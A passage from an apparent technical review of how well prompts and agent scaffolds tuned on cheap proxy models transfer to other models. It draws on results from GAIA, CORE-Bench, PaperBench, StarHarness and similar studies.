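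The searches with Qwen3-8B had a similar but smaller problem. The two reflectors can be compared on four tasks with each of three targets, and in 10 of these 12 comparisons, the reflector whose prompts scored higher on Qwen scored lower on the target. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, and choosing reflectors by their Qwen scores would have lost at most 2.8 points. A search on a cheap model can apparently produce good prompts even if scores on that model don't reliably identify which of two finished searches produced the better prompt for the target.

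### Changing only the answering model

A fairer test keeps the reflector fixed while the answering model changes. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its method, SEPO, searches for ten system prompts (standing instructions placed before a user's request) that lead a model to write in different ways. Each response uses one of the ten, chosen at random. The same open model, gpt-oss-20b, proposes the prompts and judges their quality during the search.

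The researchers searched for prompts on Qwen3-1.7B, then used those prompts on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They also ran a full search on the larger model. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses to 95 creative requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Prompts used with Qwen3-30B-A3B | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 4.66 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
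| Ten prompts without a search | 4.47 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| Ten prompts from a search on Qwen3-1.7B | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.97 |
| Ten prompts from a search on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.98 | 3.78 | 3.68 |

The prompts found on the small model did better than those found on the large model on quality and novelty, and about as well on diversity. However, the search was run only once on each model, so the large model's result may have been bad luck. Much of the gain in novelty also required no search, since a language model wrote the second set of prompts directly.

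On Qwen3-32B, the same ten prompts raised diversity by 1.28 points and novelty by 2.09, while quality fell by 0.11. There was no search on Qwen3-32B itself for comparison. Both larger models ran in compressed 4-bit versions, and the test covered only one dataset of open-ended requests. Moving prompts down to Qwen3-1.7B worked less well. Prompts from 8B Llama and 7B Mistral models gave it only about two thirds of the diversity gain that its own prompts did.

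In an earlier experiment without a strong reflector, Agrawal and colleagues ran the whole GEPA search on Qwen3-8B and moved the resulting prompts to GPT-4.1-mini. These prompts raised the average score across six tasks by 9.0 points over the starting prompts, about three quarters of the 12.2 points gained by running GEPA on GPT-4.1-mini itself. The prompts found on GPT-4.1-mini were better on five of the six tasks. But the Qwen3-8B prompts still beat those from three other optimisers that had searched directly on GPT-4.1-mini, the best of which gained 6.1 points, so the choice of optimiser mattered more in this experiment than the choice of search model.

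Oved and colleagues tested the same pair of models on four of those tasks, but used a strong reflector instead of Qwen. The table gives the borrowed prompts' average lead over GPT-4.1-mini's own prompts on the four shared tasks.

| Study | Reflector in the Qwen3-8B search | Average lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | −2.0 |
| Oved and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | +1.6 |
| Oved and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.8 |

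This fits the IFBench result, although the two studies differ in other ways. GPT-4.1-mini's own prompt scored 69.0 on HotpotQA in one study and 52.2 in the other.

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) divides the work in almost the opposite way. In this search, which improves computer programs as well as prompts, a small model writes about 90 per cent of the edits and a large model occasionally proposes a new kind of solution. The search found the best program on six of seven problems, for less money than published searches with frontier models. The programs did not have to work with a different language model afterwards, so this result is compatible with the IFBench one. In the IFBench search, Haiku's prompts were as good as Sonnet 5's on GPT-4.1-nano, the model used for the search, and fell behind only when the prompts were moved to Haiku.

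### Do weak models force clearer prompts?

Oved and colleagues suggest that searching with a weak answering model may produce prompts that transfer well. A strong model can fill gaps in its instructions, so a search on it may produce a prompt that leaves a lot unstated. A weak model fails when the instructions are ambiguous, which pushes the reflector to spell out rules and exceptions that a stronger model can also follow. They offer this as a reason why prompts can transfer successfully to stronger models, even though an earlier study, PromptBridge, found that performance dropped when prompts moved between comparable ones.

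To check, they paired prompts from cheap searches with prompts from the targets' own searches and counted signs of explicitness in 52 pairs. The cheap search's prompt was longer in 40 pairs, with a median length ratio of 1.29. It also usually had more commands and prohibitions per thousand tokens, and more words in capitals. In one pair, both prompts include an instruction to repeat the user's request word for word when asked. The instruction is written in ordinary prose in the prompt from Luna's own search, but split into six rules in the cheap search's prompt.

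They describe this as a correlation because they did not vary how explicit the prompts were and measure the effect. The paired searches also differed in both answering model and reflector, so either could be responsible for the wording. The IFBench experiment gives some reason to doubt that a weak answering model leads to better prompts. GPT-4.1-nano did worse than Haiku with each reflector, although the gap with Sonnet 5 was small. Explicit wording could still help explain why the loss was so small.

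A different prompt can also change the cost of every later query. On LiveBench-Math, the cheap search for Haiku saved $13.15, but its prompt led Haiku to write longer answers, and the extra cost would cancel the saving after about 4,400 queries. For Luna on HotpotQA, the saving would last about a million queries. In four of the twelve cases examined, the cheap search's prompt cost no more per query, so the saving was permanent.

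### When the search has nothing to work with

The method fails if the answering model's scores are so low that new prompts rarely improve on old ones in the small test and the reflector has no successes to learn from. The target model's scores may also already be about as high as a prompt can make them. On LiveBench-Math, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.4 per cent with both the starting prompt and the prompt from its own search, and 76.9 with the prompt from the cheap search. On IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1 with the starting prompt, 71.2 with the prompt from its own search and 69.7 with the prompt from the cheap search. Similar scores from the two searches are weak evidence that prompts transfer when neither search improved much on the starting prompt.

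A search can also stall when scores are well away from both extremes. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts for Qwen3-4B. Training it on all 30 problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, raised accuracy on the 2025 problems only from 47.0 to 47.2 per cent. GEPA scored 46.9 per cent.

They explain this by comparing the noise in the prompts' scores with the real differences between prompts. Extra problems reduce the noise, but can also reduce the real differences, because a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. On AIME, the real differences shrank faster than the noise. This corresponds to a small true spread and low reliability in the earlier formula for the gain from choosing by proxy.

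The proposed remedy, p1, trains on the few problems where results vary most between prompts. Training on two problems raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0 per cent. The resulting prompt told the model to record all its thinking, including doubts and dead ends, whereas GEPA's prompt contained facts about particular geometry problems. The choice of problems mattered a lot, since training on another pair gave 50.1 per cent and training on one particular problem alone lowered accuracy to 45.0. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, training on the full set worked better.

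The best pairs of problems for Qwen3-4B also differed from those for Qwen3-1.7B. An evaluator who uses a cheap model to pick the most informative questions may therefore pick ones that are less informative about prompts for the target model. Gao and colleagues found that the prompt from the two-problem search on Qwen3-4B also improved Qwen3-30B-A3B's results. This is further evidence that gains transfer within a model family, but they did not compare that prompt with one from a search on the larger model, so the regret is unknown.

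## The same scaffolds run with different models

A crossed design runs every scaffold with every model on the same tasks. Starace compared a plain loop with a scaffold in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out, using the harder questions in GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Planning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 26.6 points and lowered that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6.9. With two scaffolds and two models, the interaction is the difference between these effects, here 33.5 points. If it were zero, changing the scaffold would have the same effect on both models, and measuring that effect on the cheaper model would be enough.

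### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace's other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. The third scaffold has a planner, an actor and a rater that can send an answer back. Level 1 had 53 questions and the harder Level 2 had 86. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting any data, so the results could not have influenced them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding attempts that a software fault cut short. The gap is the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

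| Model | Level | Plain loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25.0 |
| Sonnet | 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13.4 |
| Opus | 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini | 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 3.8 |
| Haiku | 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Sonnet | 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
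| Opus | 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini | 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1, and Haiku's was 25. Starace had also predicted that more capable models would have smaller gaps. From the least to the most capable Claude model, the gaps were 25, 13 and 3 points at Level 1, as predicted, but 26, 22 and 28 at Level 2. Starace rejected this second prediction because Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds at Level 2. In a statistical test, the scaffold's effect varied between models by far more than chance would produce.

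### Choosing a scaffold for Opus by testing on Haiku

Haiku did best with the planner, actor and rater at both levels, so an evaluator using Haiku as a proxy would have chosen that scaffold for every other model. The next table shows the result of that choice, again without the faulty attempts.

| Target | Level | Target's best scaffold | Gain over plain loop from Haiku's choice | Selection regret |
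|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 1 | Plan, then execute | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Opus | 1 | Plan, then execute | −2.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini | 1 | Plan, then execute | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | Plan, then execute | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Sonnet | 2 | Planner, actor, rater | 22.1 | 0 |
| Opus | 2 | Planner, actor, rater | 27.9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 2 | Plan, then execute | 5.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | Plan, then execute | 1.6 | 4.3 |

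The scaffold that scored best with Haiku was also the best for Opus at Level 2, but at Level 1 it scored 2.9 points below Opus's best. It beat the plain loop in seven of the eight cases, although the advantage was clearly larger than chance only for Sonnet at both levels and Opus at Level 2. The gains mostly transferred, but with Gemini at Level 2 the scaffold scored well below the best one.

Shortlisting Haiku's top two scaffolds would not have prevented that regret, because the shortlist would have excluded plan-then-execute, the best scaffold for Gemini. Haiku did worst with plan-then-execute, scoring about 25 points lower than with its best scaffold. Yet plan-then-execute was the best scaffold for all four targets at Level 1 and for two of them at Level 2.

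Sonnet would have been a better proxy for Opus than Haiku. Sonnet's best scaffold was also Opus's best at both levels, though by only half a point at Level 1. For Gemini at Level 2, choosing the scaffold by Sonnet's scores would have led to the same 10.9-point regret as choosing it by Haiku's.

Sonnet might not have saved money, though. With the plain loop at Level 1, Starace estimated that each correct answer cost $0.44 with Sonnet and $0.24 with Opus. Multiplying by accuracy gives about $0.29 per attempt for Sonnet and $0.20 for Opus. Sonnet costs less per token but used more tokens. An evaluator should therefore compare the costs of a few complete runs before assuming that a lower-priced model is a cheaper proxy.

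### Weaknesses in the GAIA comparison

A software fault affects several of these results. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that Anthropic's own published software library could not read. The fault spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models using the two structured scaffolds. Starace reports results both with these attempts excluded and with them counted as wrong.

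Counting the excluded attempts as wrong halves Opus's gap at Level 2, from 27.9 to 14.0 points. At Level 1, it makes the plain loop Opus's best scaffold and widens the gap from 2.9 to 12.6 points. Haiku's two best scaffolds then tie at Level 1, so the regret for Opus would be zero or 6.9 points, depending on which of the two the evaluator picked. Leaving the attempts out is probably fairer, but it assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. If the fault was more common on difficult questions, the 27.9-point gap is too large.

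The plain loop had a web browser, while the structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with the loop measure the effects of tools and structure together. The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of structure. At Level 2, the planner, actor and rater scaffold scored higher than plan-then-execute by 26.2 points with Haiku, 3.5 with Sonnet and 1.3 with Opus, but lower by 4.3 points with GPT-5.5 and 10.9 with Gemini.

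This fairer comparison still shows a large interaction, since Haiku and Gemini differ by 37 points. But it weakens the case against the prediction about capability. Among the Claude models, the weakest was by far the most sensitive to structure at both levels. Opus's large gap at Level 2 comes almost entirely from its poor results with the plain loop, which the loop's tools may partly explain.

Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on but left it off to control costs. A written plan may serve some of the same purpose as private reasoning, so the structured scaffolds might help less with reasoning on. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The data were incomplete for 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level, all involving Claude models.

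### Reproducing research results

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models with three scaffolds each on a revised version of CORE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to get the code working and answer questions about the results. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source scaffolds that work with models from different companies. The third scaffold, in the last column, is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

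| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Model company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 or 97.4 |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 but by far the worst for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who chose it based on Opus 4.6 and then used it with GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort would have scored 43.6 points lower than with Codex CLI. Using Opus 4.5 to choose a scaffold for its successor, Opus 4.6, would have been much safer. The evaluator would have chosen Claude Code, which scored 7.7 points lower than CORE-Agent on Opus 4.6.

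Even that regret is uncertain, because the benchmark has only 39 tasks. Opus 4.6 solved three more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, and if chance alone decided those three, all of them would favor the same scaffold a quarter of the time. Reasoning settings also varied between scaffolds. For example, Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 did much worse with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI, and that gap is too large for chance to explain. Both runs used the same reasoning setting.

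OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) provides a smaller example of the same reversal. Its agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch and can earn partial credit. With a basic scaffold, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0. A second scaffold removed the option of finishing early and told the model to work one step at a time. It raised o1's score by 11.2 points to 24.4 but lowered Claude's by 4.9 points to 16.1, so an evaluator who chose the scaffold by testing one model would have chosen the worse one for the other.

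### A stable ranking of models is a different result

Some studies report that agents keep their rank order when scaffolds change. Ndzomga, for example, studied 33 scaffolds and found that the order remained stable even though agents' scores became harder to predict. This doesn't contradict these reversals, because it concerns how agents rank, while an evaluator choosing a scaffold by proxy needs to know whether better scaffolds stay ahead when the model changes.

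The same data can give different answers to these questions. If every model runs with every scaffold, two correlations summarise the agreement:

correlation between scaffolds in how they rank models = M / (M + I)

correlation between models in how they rank scaffolds = S / (S + I)

Here M is the variance of the model effects, S is the variance of the scaffold effects, and I is the variance of the interaction, including any noise. The interaction weakens both correlations, but it changes the ranking less for whichever varies more, the model effects or the scaffold effects.

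In Starace's Level 2 results, M is about 291, S about 49 and I about 82, so the correlation is 0.78 for ranking models and 0.38 for ranking scaffolds. Three scaffolds are too few to estimate the scaffold correlation precisely, and Haiku's low scores account for much of M. Although the correlation was higher for models, each scaffold had a different top model. GPT-5.5 came first with the plain loop, Opus with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini with plan-then-execute. Sonnet and Haiku were always fourth and fifth.

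*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how consistently models compare with one another across scaffolds on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its measure is similar to the formula for ranking models, with extra terms for differences between tasks. The estimate was 0.85 for the original, harder version of CORE-Bench. For Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites, it was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to 0.58.

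CORE-Bench's high figure is compatible with GPT-5.4's collapse in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard has results there for 34 models, which probably differ so much in ability that most keep the same rank under any reasonable scaffold. Those differences raise M but provide no evidence about S.

The leaderboard has little data for ranking scaffolds because no benchmark has more than three. On each of the six benchmarks with two scaffolds, the number of models that ran with both is the number of model-scaffold pairs minus the number of models.

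| Benchmark | Models | Models run with both scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21 | 13 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 12 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 10 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 |
| USACO | 13 | 1 |

Only one model was run with both scaffolds on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, so the data cannot show whether the better scaffold depends on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* pools all nine benchmarks and finds no clear evidence that models vary more than scaffolds, or the reverse. It does find an 84 per cent probability that the choice of scaffold has more effect than the choice of model on which tasks an agent solves. A scaffold can therefore be useful for a specific task even if it does not raise the average score.

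### Thirty scaffolds on four models

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests a much longer list of scaffolds that guide a model as it repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score on a mathematical problem. The first problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The second, the Heilbronn problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The third is to find a function that scores well on a formula known as an autocorrelation inequality.

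The baseline scaffold always rewrites the best program found so far. Others choose from the best 10 or 20, sometimes return to an arbitrary earlier program, or use more complex search methods. The study tested 30 scaffolds on two Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and two GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Each scaffold ran five times on each combination of model and problem.

No scaffold was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The most promising one returned to a random earlier program 20 per cent of the time. Its improvement over the baseline had a p-value of 0.023, which rose to 0.678 after correcting for the number of scaffolds tested. OpenEvolve, a popular and much more complicated scaffold, was among the worst, but its settings differed between models, so the comparison is not exact.

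Ten of the scaffolds had the same selection rules on all four models. These include the baseline, the scaffolds that choose from the best 10 or 20 programs, and several that return to earlier programs at different rates. Gupta and colleagues did not publish the agreement between models on these ten, but it can be calculated from their average scores. The target in the table is the 120-billion-parameter model. Regret is in hundredths of the maximum score, and the last row gives the expected regret from choosing at random.

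| Proxy | Spearman: circles | Spearman: Heilbronn | Spearman: function | Regret: circles | Regret: Heilbronn | Regret: function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 or 1.2 |
| Random choice | | | | 0.7 | 5.8 | 0.6 |

On both geometry problems, the scaffold that worked best with GPT-OSS-20B, a model from the target's own family, was also the target's best. On the function problem, the scaffold that worked best with GPT-OSS-20B did worse on the target than a random pick would. Scores from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a higher average correlation with the target's scores than GPT-OSS-20B's did. Qwen3-4B's results were a poor predictor of the target's on both geometry problems.

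These results are too noisy to establish which proxy is best. Each correlation covers ten scaffolds, and all except the baseline have only five runs per model and problem. The models' budgets also differed. The Qwen models attempted 1,600 rewrites per run, GPT-OSS-20B attempted 320 and the target attempted 160, so a scaffold that works best over a long search may have had too few attempts on the target. One scaffold, which always returned to a random earlier program, was the worst on circle packing with every model, and this raises the correlations for that problem. Without that scaffold, they fall to 0.57, −0.20 and 0.58.

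Some gains were still consistent across models. Returning to an earlier program 20 per cent of the time improved the average Heilbronn score on all four models. At 30 per cent, three models still beat the baseline, but Qwen3-4B's average fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Someone testing only on Qwen3-4B would have rejected the 30 per cent setting, even though it helped the target model.

Gupta and colleagues suggest starting several scaffolds on the target model and dropping those that make slow progress. Halfway through a run, the best score so far had a Spearman correlation above 0.70 with the final score in 11 of the 12 combinations. This is partly automatic, because the best score can never fall during a run. After a tenth of the run, the correlation was only 0 to 0.47.

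They simulated this method using the results they had already collected. The best schedule began with 12 scaffolds and cut them to five, two and then one after successive quarters of the run. It used the equivalent of five full runs and reached an average score of 85.75, compared with 84.35 for five runs of the baseline and 82.49 for five runs of a scaffold picked at random. The advantage over the baseline was modest, but the method works without assuming that the same scaffold would be best for another model. It does need a reliable score during the run, which many agent tasks do not provide.

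### Why a scaffold helps one model and hinders another

A scaffold that corrects a mistake helps only the models that make it. In PaperBench, o1 often stopped long before its time ran out, so removing the option to finish early addressed a problem it had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain. The new step-by-step instructions may also have disrupted an approach that was already working for it.

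The document questions in GAIA show a similar problem on a small scale. With the plain loop, GPT-5.5 answered all ten Level 2 document questions correctly on every attempt, so extra steps could only match that score or lower it. Starace's figures imply that with the planner, actor and rater, it failed three of 30 attempts, though three failures could easily be bad luck.

Haiku had the opposite problem with plan-then-execute. In that scaffold, the model must write a plan before it has seen any search results or files, and the executor is instructed to follow it. A model that writes a poor plan may then spend the whole run following it. The planner, actor and rater scaffold lets the model revise its plan after a rejected answer. This difference would explain why Haiku did so much better with revision while Gemini did better without it. Starace did not test this explanation, and confirming it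 would require comparing the plans themselves.

The records of tool errors provide some indirect support. At Level 2, agents that hit a tool error still reached the correct answer 57 per cent of the time with the planner, actor and rater, 51 per cent with plan-then-execute and 38 per cent with the plain loop. These figures are averages over the five models, and they cover different errors in each scaffold because the plain loop made about 22 tool calls per attempt and the structured scaffolds made six to nine.

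Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to classify how agents worked in 390 CORE-Bench runs. Changing the scaffold changed how the same model solved a task. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a graph in 1 per cent of cases with Codex CLI and 56 per cent with CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 also read graphs more often with CORE-Agent, in 31 per cent of cases.

Reading a graph succeeded 93 per cent of the time after the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code. Agents that repaired the code directly succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for those that rewrote it from scratch. The difference was about the same on tasks where agents had tried both approaches, so it is not due only to agents rewriting code on harder tasks. Agents repaired the code directly 82 per cent of the time in Codex CLI and 49 per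 cent in CORE-Agent.

In one task, whether a scaffold's weakness mattered depended on the model. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist or belonged to another run. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the same kind of broken link and ran the code successfully. In Codex CLI and OpenCode, GPT-5.4 diagnosed a different technical fault in the same task and solved it, so it was capable of this kind of repair.

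Scaffolds with the same average score can still fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 per cent of tasks with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across all models, CORE-Agent's failures were mostly wrong calculations, while OpenCode's were mostly timeouts, missing software and abandoned attempts. An evaluator can look for these patterns in a few runs on the target before running a full comparison. For example, if a scaffold scored higher on the proxy because it prevented timeouts, and the target rarely times out, the advantage is unlikely to transfer.

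## Scaffolds found by automated search and given new models

A language model can also look for recurring failures in an agent's records and rewrite the scaffold to prevent them. Researchers usually run this search with one model, and some then try the scaffold with others. They report gains in most of these trials but rarely compare the reused scaffold with one made for the new model, so it is usually unknown how much performance is lost by reusing it.

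### How a search works

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two early methods of automated scaffold search. Automated Design of Agentic Systems searches over agent designs written as code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine treats an agent as software that modifies itself and tests the results. A successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, ran its search with GPT-5-mini, and the resulting agent was then tested with GPT-5. An evaluator using a small model as a proxy for a larger one would make the same move.

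Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, use a typical recent method. Their main benchmark, GAIA2, consists of assistant tasks on simulated smartphones, and the training, development and test tasks come from different simulated owners. The search repeats four steps:

1. Run the current scaffold on a small batch of training tasks.
2. Have a coding agent read the records and the scaffold's source code, work out why runs failed, and edit the prompts, the tools or the control loop.
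3. Run the edited scaffold on the same batch, and if it does better, on the development tasks too.
4. Record which tasks the edit fixed or broke, and use that record to build the next candidate, which can combine earlier edits.

When the budget runs out, the candidate with the best development score becomes the final scaffold and is then evaluated on the test tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as both the editor and the model doing the tasks, the search raised the test score from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent.

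When Park and colleagues removed the development tasks and the record of lessons, the search produced a scaffold that scored 50.6 per cent, worse than the one it started from. One edit added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. After that edit, the agent failed 22 per cent of the development tasks that the original scaffold had solved, up from 8 per cent.

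Producing each edit cost $14.56 on average, or about $730 over the 50 rounds, not including the cost of running tasks. A cheaper task model would not reduce this cost, so using one as a proxy saves less here than in a prompt search, where most of the cost comes from running the questions.

### From small models, and from middling ones

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, tested transfer from smaller to larger models. They left the scaffold's code unchanged and added two trained parts, a store of lessons from past attempts and a small model that picks which lessons to show. They trained both parts on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and moved them to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They also trained them on Qwen3-32B and moved them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

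Transferring the store of lessons and the picker together came closer to the results of training on the target model than transferring either one alone. Training on the target raised the larger Llama from 60.4 to 78.8 per cent and Gemini from 38.3 to 62.3. But the transfer comparison leaves out the target's score without stored lessons, so it doesn't by itself establish how much of that gain transferring both achieved.

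Other searches started with more capable models. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with a bare scaffold and searched over six parts of it, including its tools, its memory and the order of its model calls. The agent also adjusts the scaffold to each new task, using records of similar tasks from the search. Average success across six other models rose by 9.8 points, though some of them may have gained little. On new sets of tasks, the scaffold helped only in some cases.

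Zhang and colleagues started their search from a single shell command and a short prompt. In five rounds, GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54 to 66 per cent. They rejected any edit that mentioned a particular task or test, to stop the search from memorising its tasks. They report that the scaffold also worked well with other models.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, give more detail about where the gains occurred. They searched with GPT-5.4 on three kinds of office work: diagnosing faults in computer systems (ITBench), service-desk requests (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and finance workflows (AutomationBench). They then ran each finished scaffold, unchanged, with one stronger and two weaker models. The last column shows the gain divided by the points the model was missing at the start.

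| Benchmark | Model | Default scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain | Share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6 | 70.0 | 44.4 | 60% |
| ITBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 | 79.4 | 46.3 | 69% |
| ITBench | GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 58% |
| ITBench | GPT-5.5 | 50.8 | 78.7 | 27.9 | 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Qwen3.6-27B | 18.2 | 38.8 | 20.6 | 25% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.6 | 31.1 | 17.5 | 20% |
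| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 43.7 | 20.4 | 27% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.5 | 37.8 | 48.5 | 10.7 | 17% |
| AutomationBench | Qwen3.6-27B | 48.2 | 75.5 | 27.3 | 53% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6 | 70.0 | 40.4 | 57% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.4 | 57.1 | 83.2 | 26.1 | 61% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.5 | 59.6 | 84.9 | 25.3 | 63% |

### How the starting score affects the gain

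GPT-5.5 had the highest starting score and the smallest gain on every benchmark. But within each benchmark, the models gained a fairly similar share of the points they were missing at the start. This suggests a rough way to predict a large model's gain from a small model's. GPT-5.4-mini gained 46.3, 17.5 and 40.4 points on the three benchmarks. Applying its shares to GPT-5.5's starting scores predicts gains of 34, 13 and 23 points. GPT-5.5 actually gained 27.9, 10.7 and 25.3, which is much closer to these predictions than to GPT-5.4-mini's gains. The prediction requires the large model's score with the default scaffold.

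If every scaffold always gained a fixed share of the missing points, whatever the model, gains would shrink on strong models but the order of the scaffolds would never change. The order can change only if the share varies between models, or if a scaffold also breaks things that a model already did correctly. Suppose a model starts with a score of s, and a scaffold fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones:

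gain = f × (1 − s) − b × s

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones on four benchmarks about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Their eight best scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini fixed 83 per cent of its wrong answers on average and spoiled 7 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, the gain falls to zero when s, the model's score without the scaffold, is about 0.92, and a model that scored higher would do worse with the scaffold.

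Something similar happened with a stronger target model. Five models each wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 per cent without a scaffold and gained 26.2 points with one, while Gemini averaged 76.1 per cent and gained 11.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini improved in all 20 pairings of writer and benchmark, but Gemini got worse in 9 of 20. Gemini fell from 98 to 96 per cent on one benchmark and from 82 to 77 on another. The second fall started well below 92 per cent, so those scaffolds must have fixed less or spoiled more than the formula's example assumes. Each scaffold was written and tuned for the model that used it, and one written for a different model could easily do more damage.

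Qian and colleagues call the pattern a "headroom law" and report a correlation of 0.75 between the room for improvement and the gain. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated from the starting score. Some of their scaffolds also barely used the target model. Three answered at least 98 per cent of the questions with ordinary code or fixed rules and scored 88 to 91 per cent. A scaffold like that would give almost any model the same score, so it would greatly raise a weak model's score and lower the score of a model that started at 95 per cent.

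Weaker models don't always gain more from a scaffold. When Park and colleagues moved their Opus scaffold to Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's score rose 5.6 points, from 30.0 to 35.6 per cent, compared with a gain of 9.0 points for Opus. Haiku gained only 8 per cent of the points it had been missing, while Opus gained 19 per cent. Some of the edits may address mistakes specific to Opus, or require more skill than Haiku has, but Park and colleagues did not test either explanation.

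### Why gains on every model are weaker evidence than they seem

In the StarHarness study, the evolved scaffolds improved performance on all nine pairings of benchmark and new model. This is good evidence that these particular scaffolds beat the default on other models. It doesn't show that they are the best scaffolds for those models, because several things could produce the same gains even if each model had a different best scaffold.

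The default scaffold may simply have been poor. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, it scored 23.3 per cent and the evolved one 43.7, but Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding scaffold, scored 41.7 without any search. Switching to an existing scaffold would therefore have achieved most of the gain. Both Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with almost nothing, which makes it easier to see what the search added but also makes the starting point easy to beat.

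Some of the edits were repairs that would help almost any model. The EnterpriseOps-Gym server rejects requests containing certain empty values, and the evolved scaffold removes them before sending. On AutomationBench, another edit tells the model to calculate relative dates from the simulated clock. Gains from such repairs should carry over well to new models, but they are little reason to expect the better of two working scaffolds to stay better.

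Esakkiraja and colleagues report transfer scores for whole benchmarks, which include some tasks used in the search. With GPT-5.4 on ITBench, the gain was 45.0 points on the search tasks and 31.7 on the held-out tasks. On AutomationBench, the gain was larger on the held-out tasks, so including search tasks doesn't always inflate the result.

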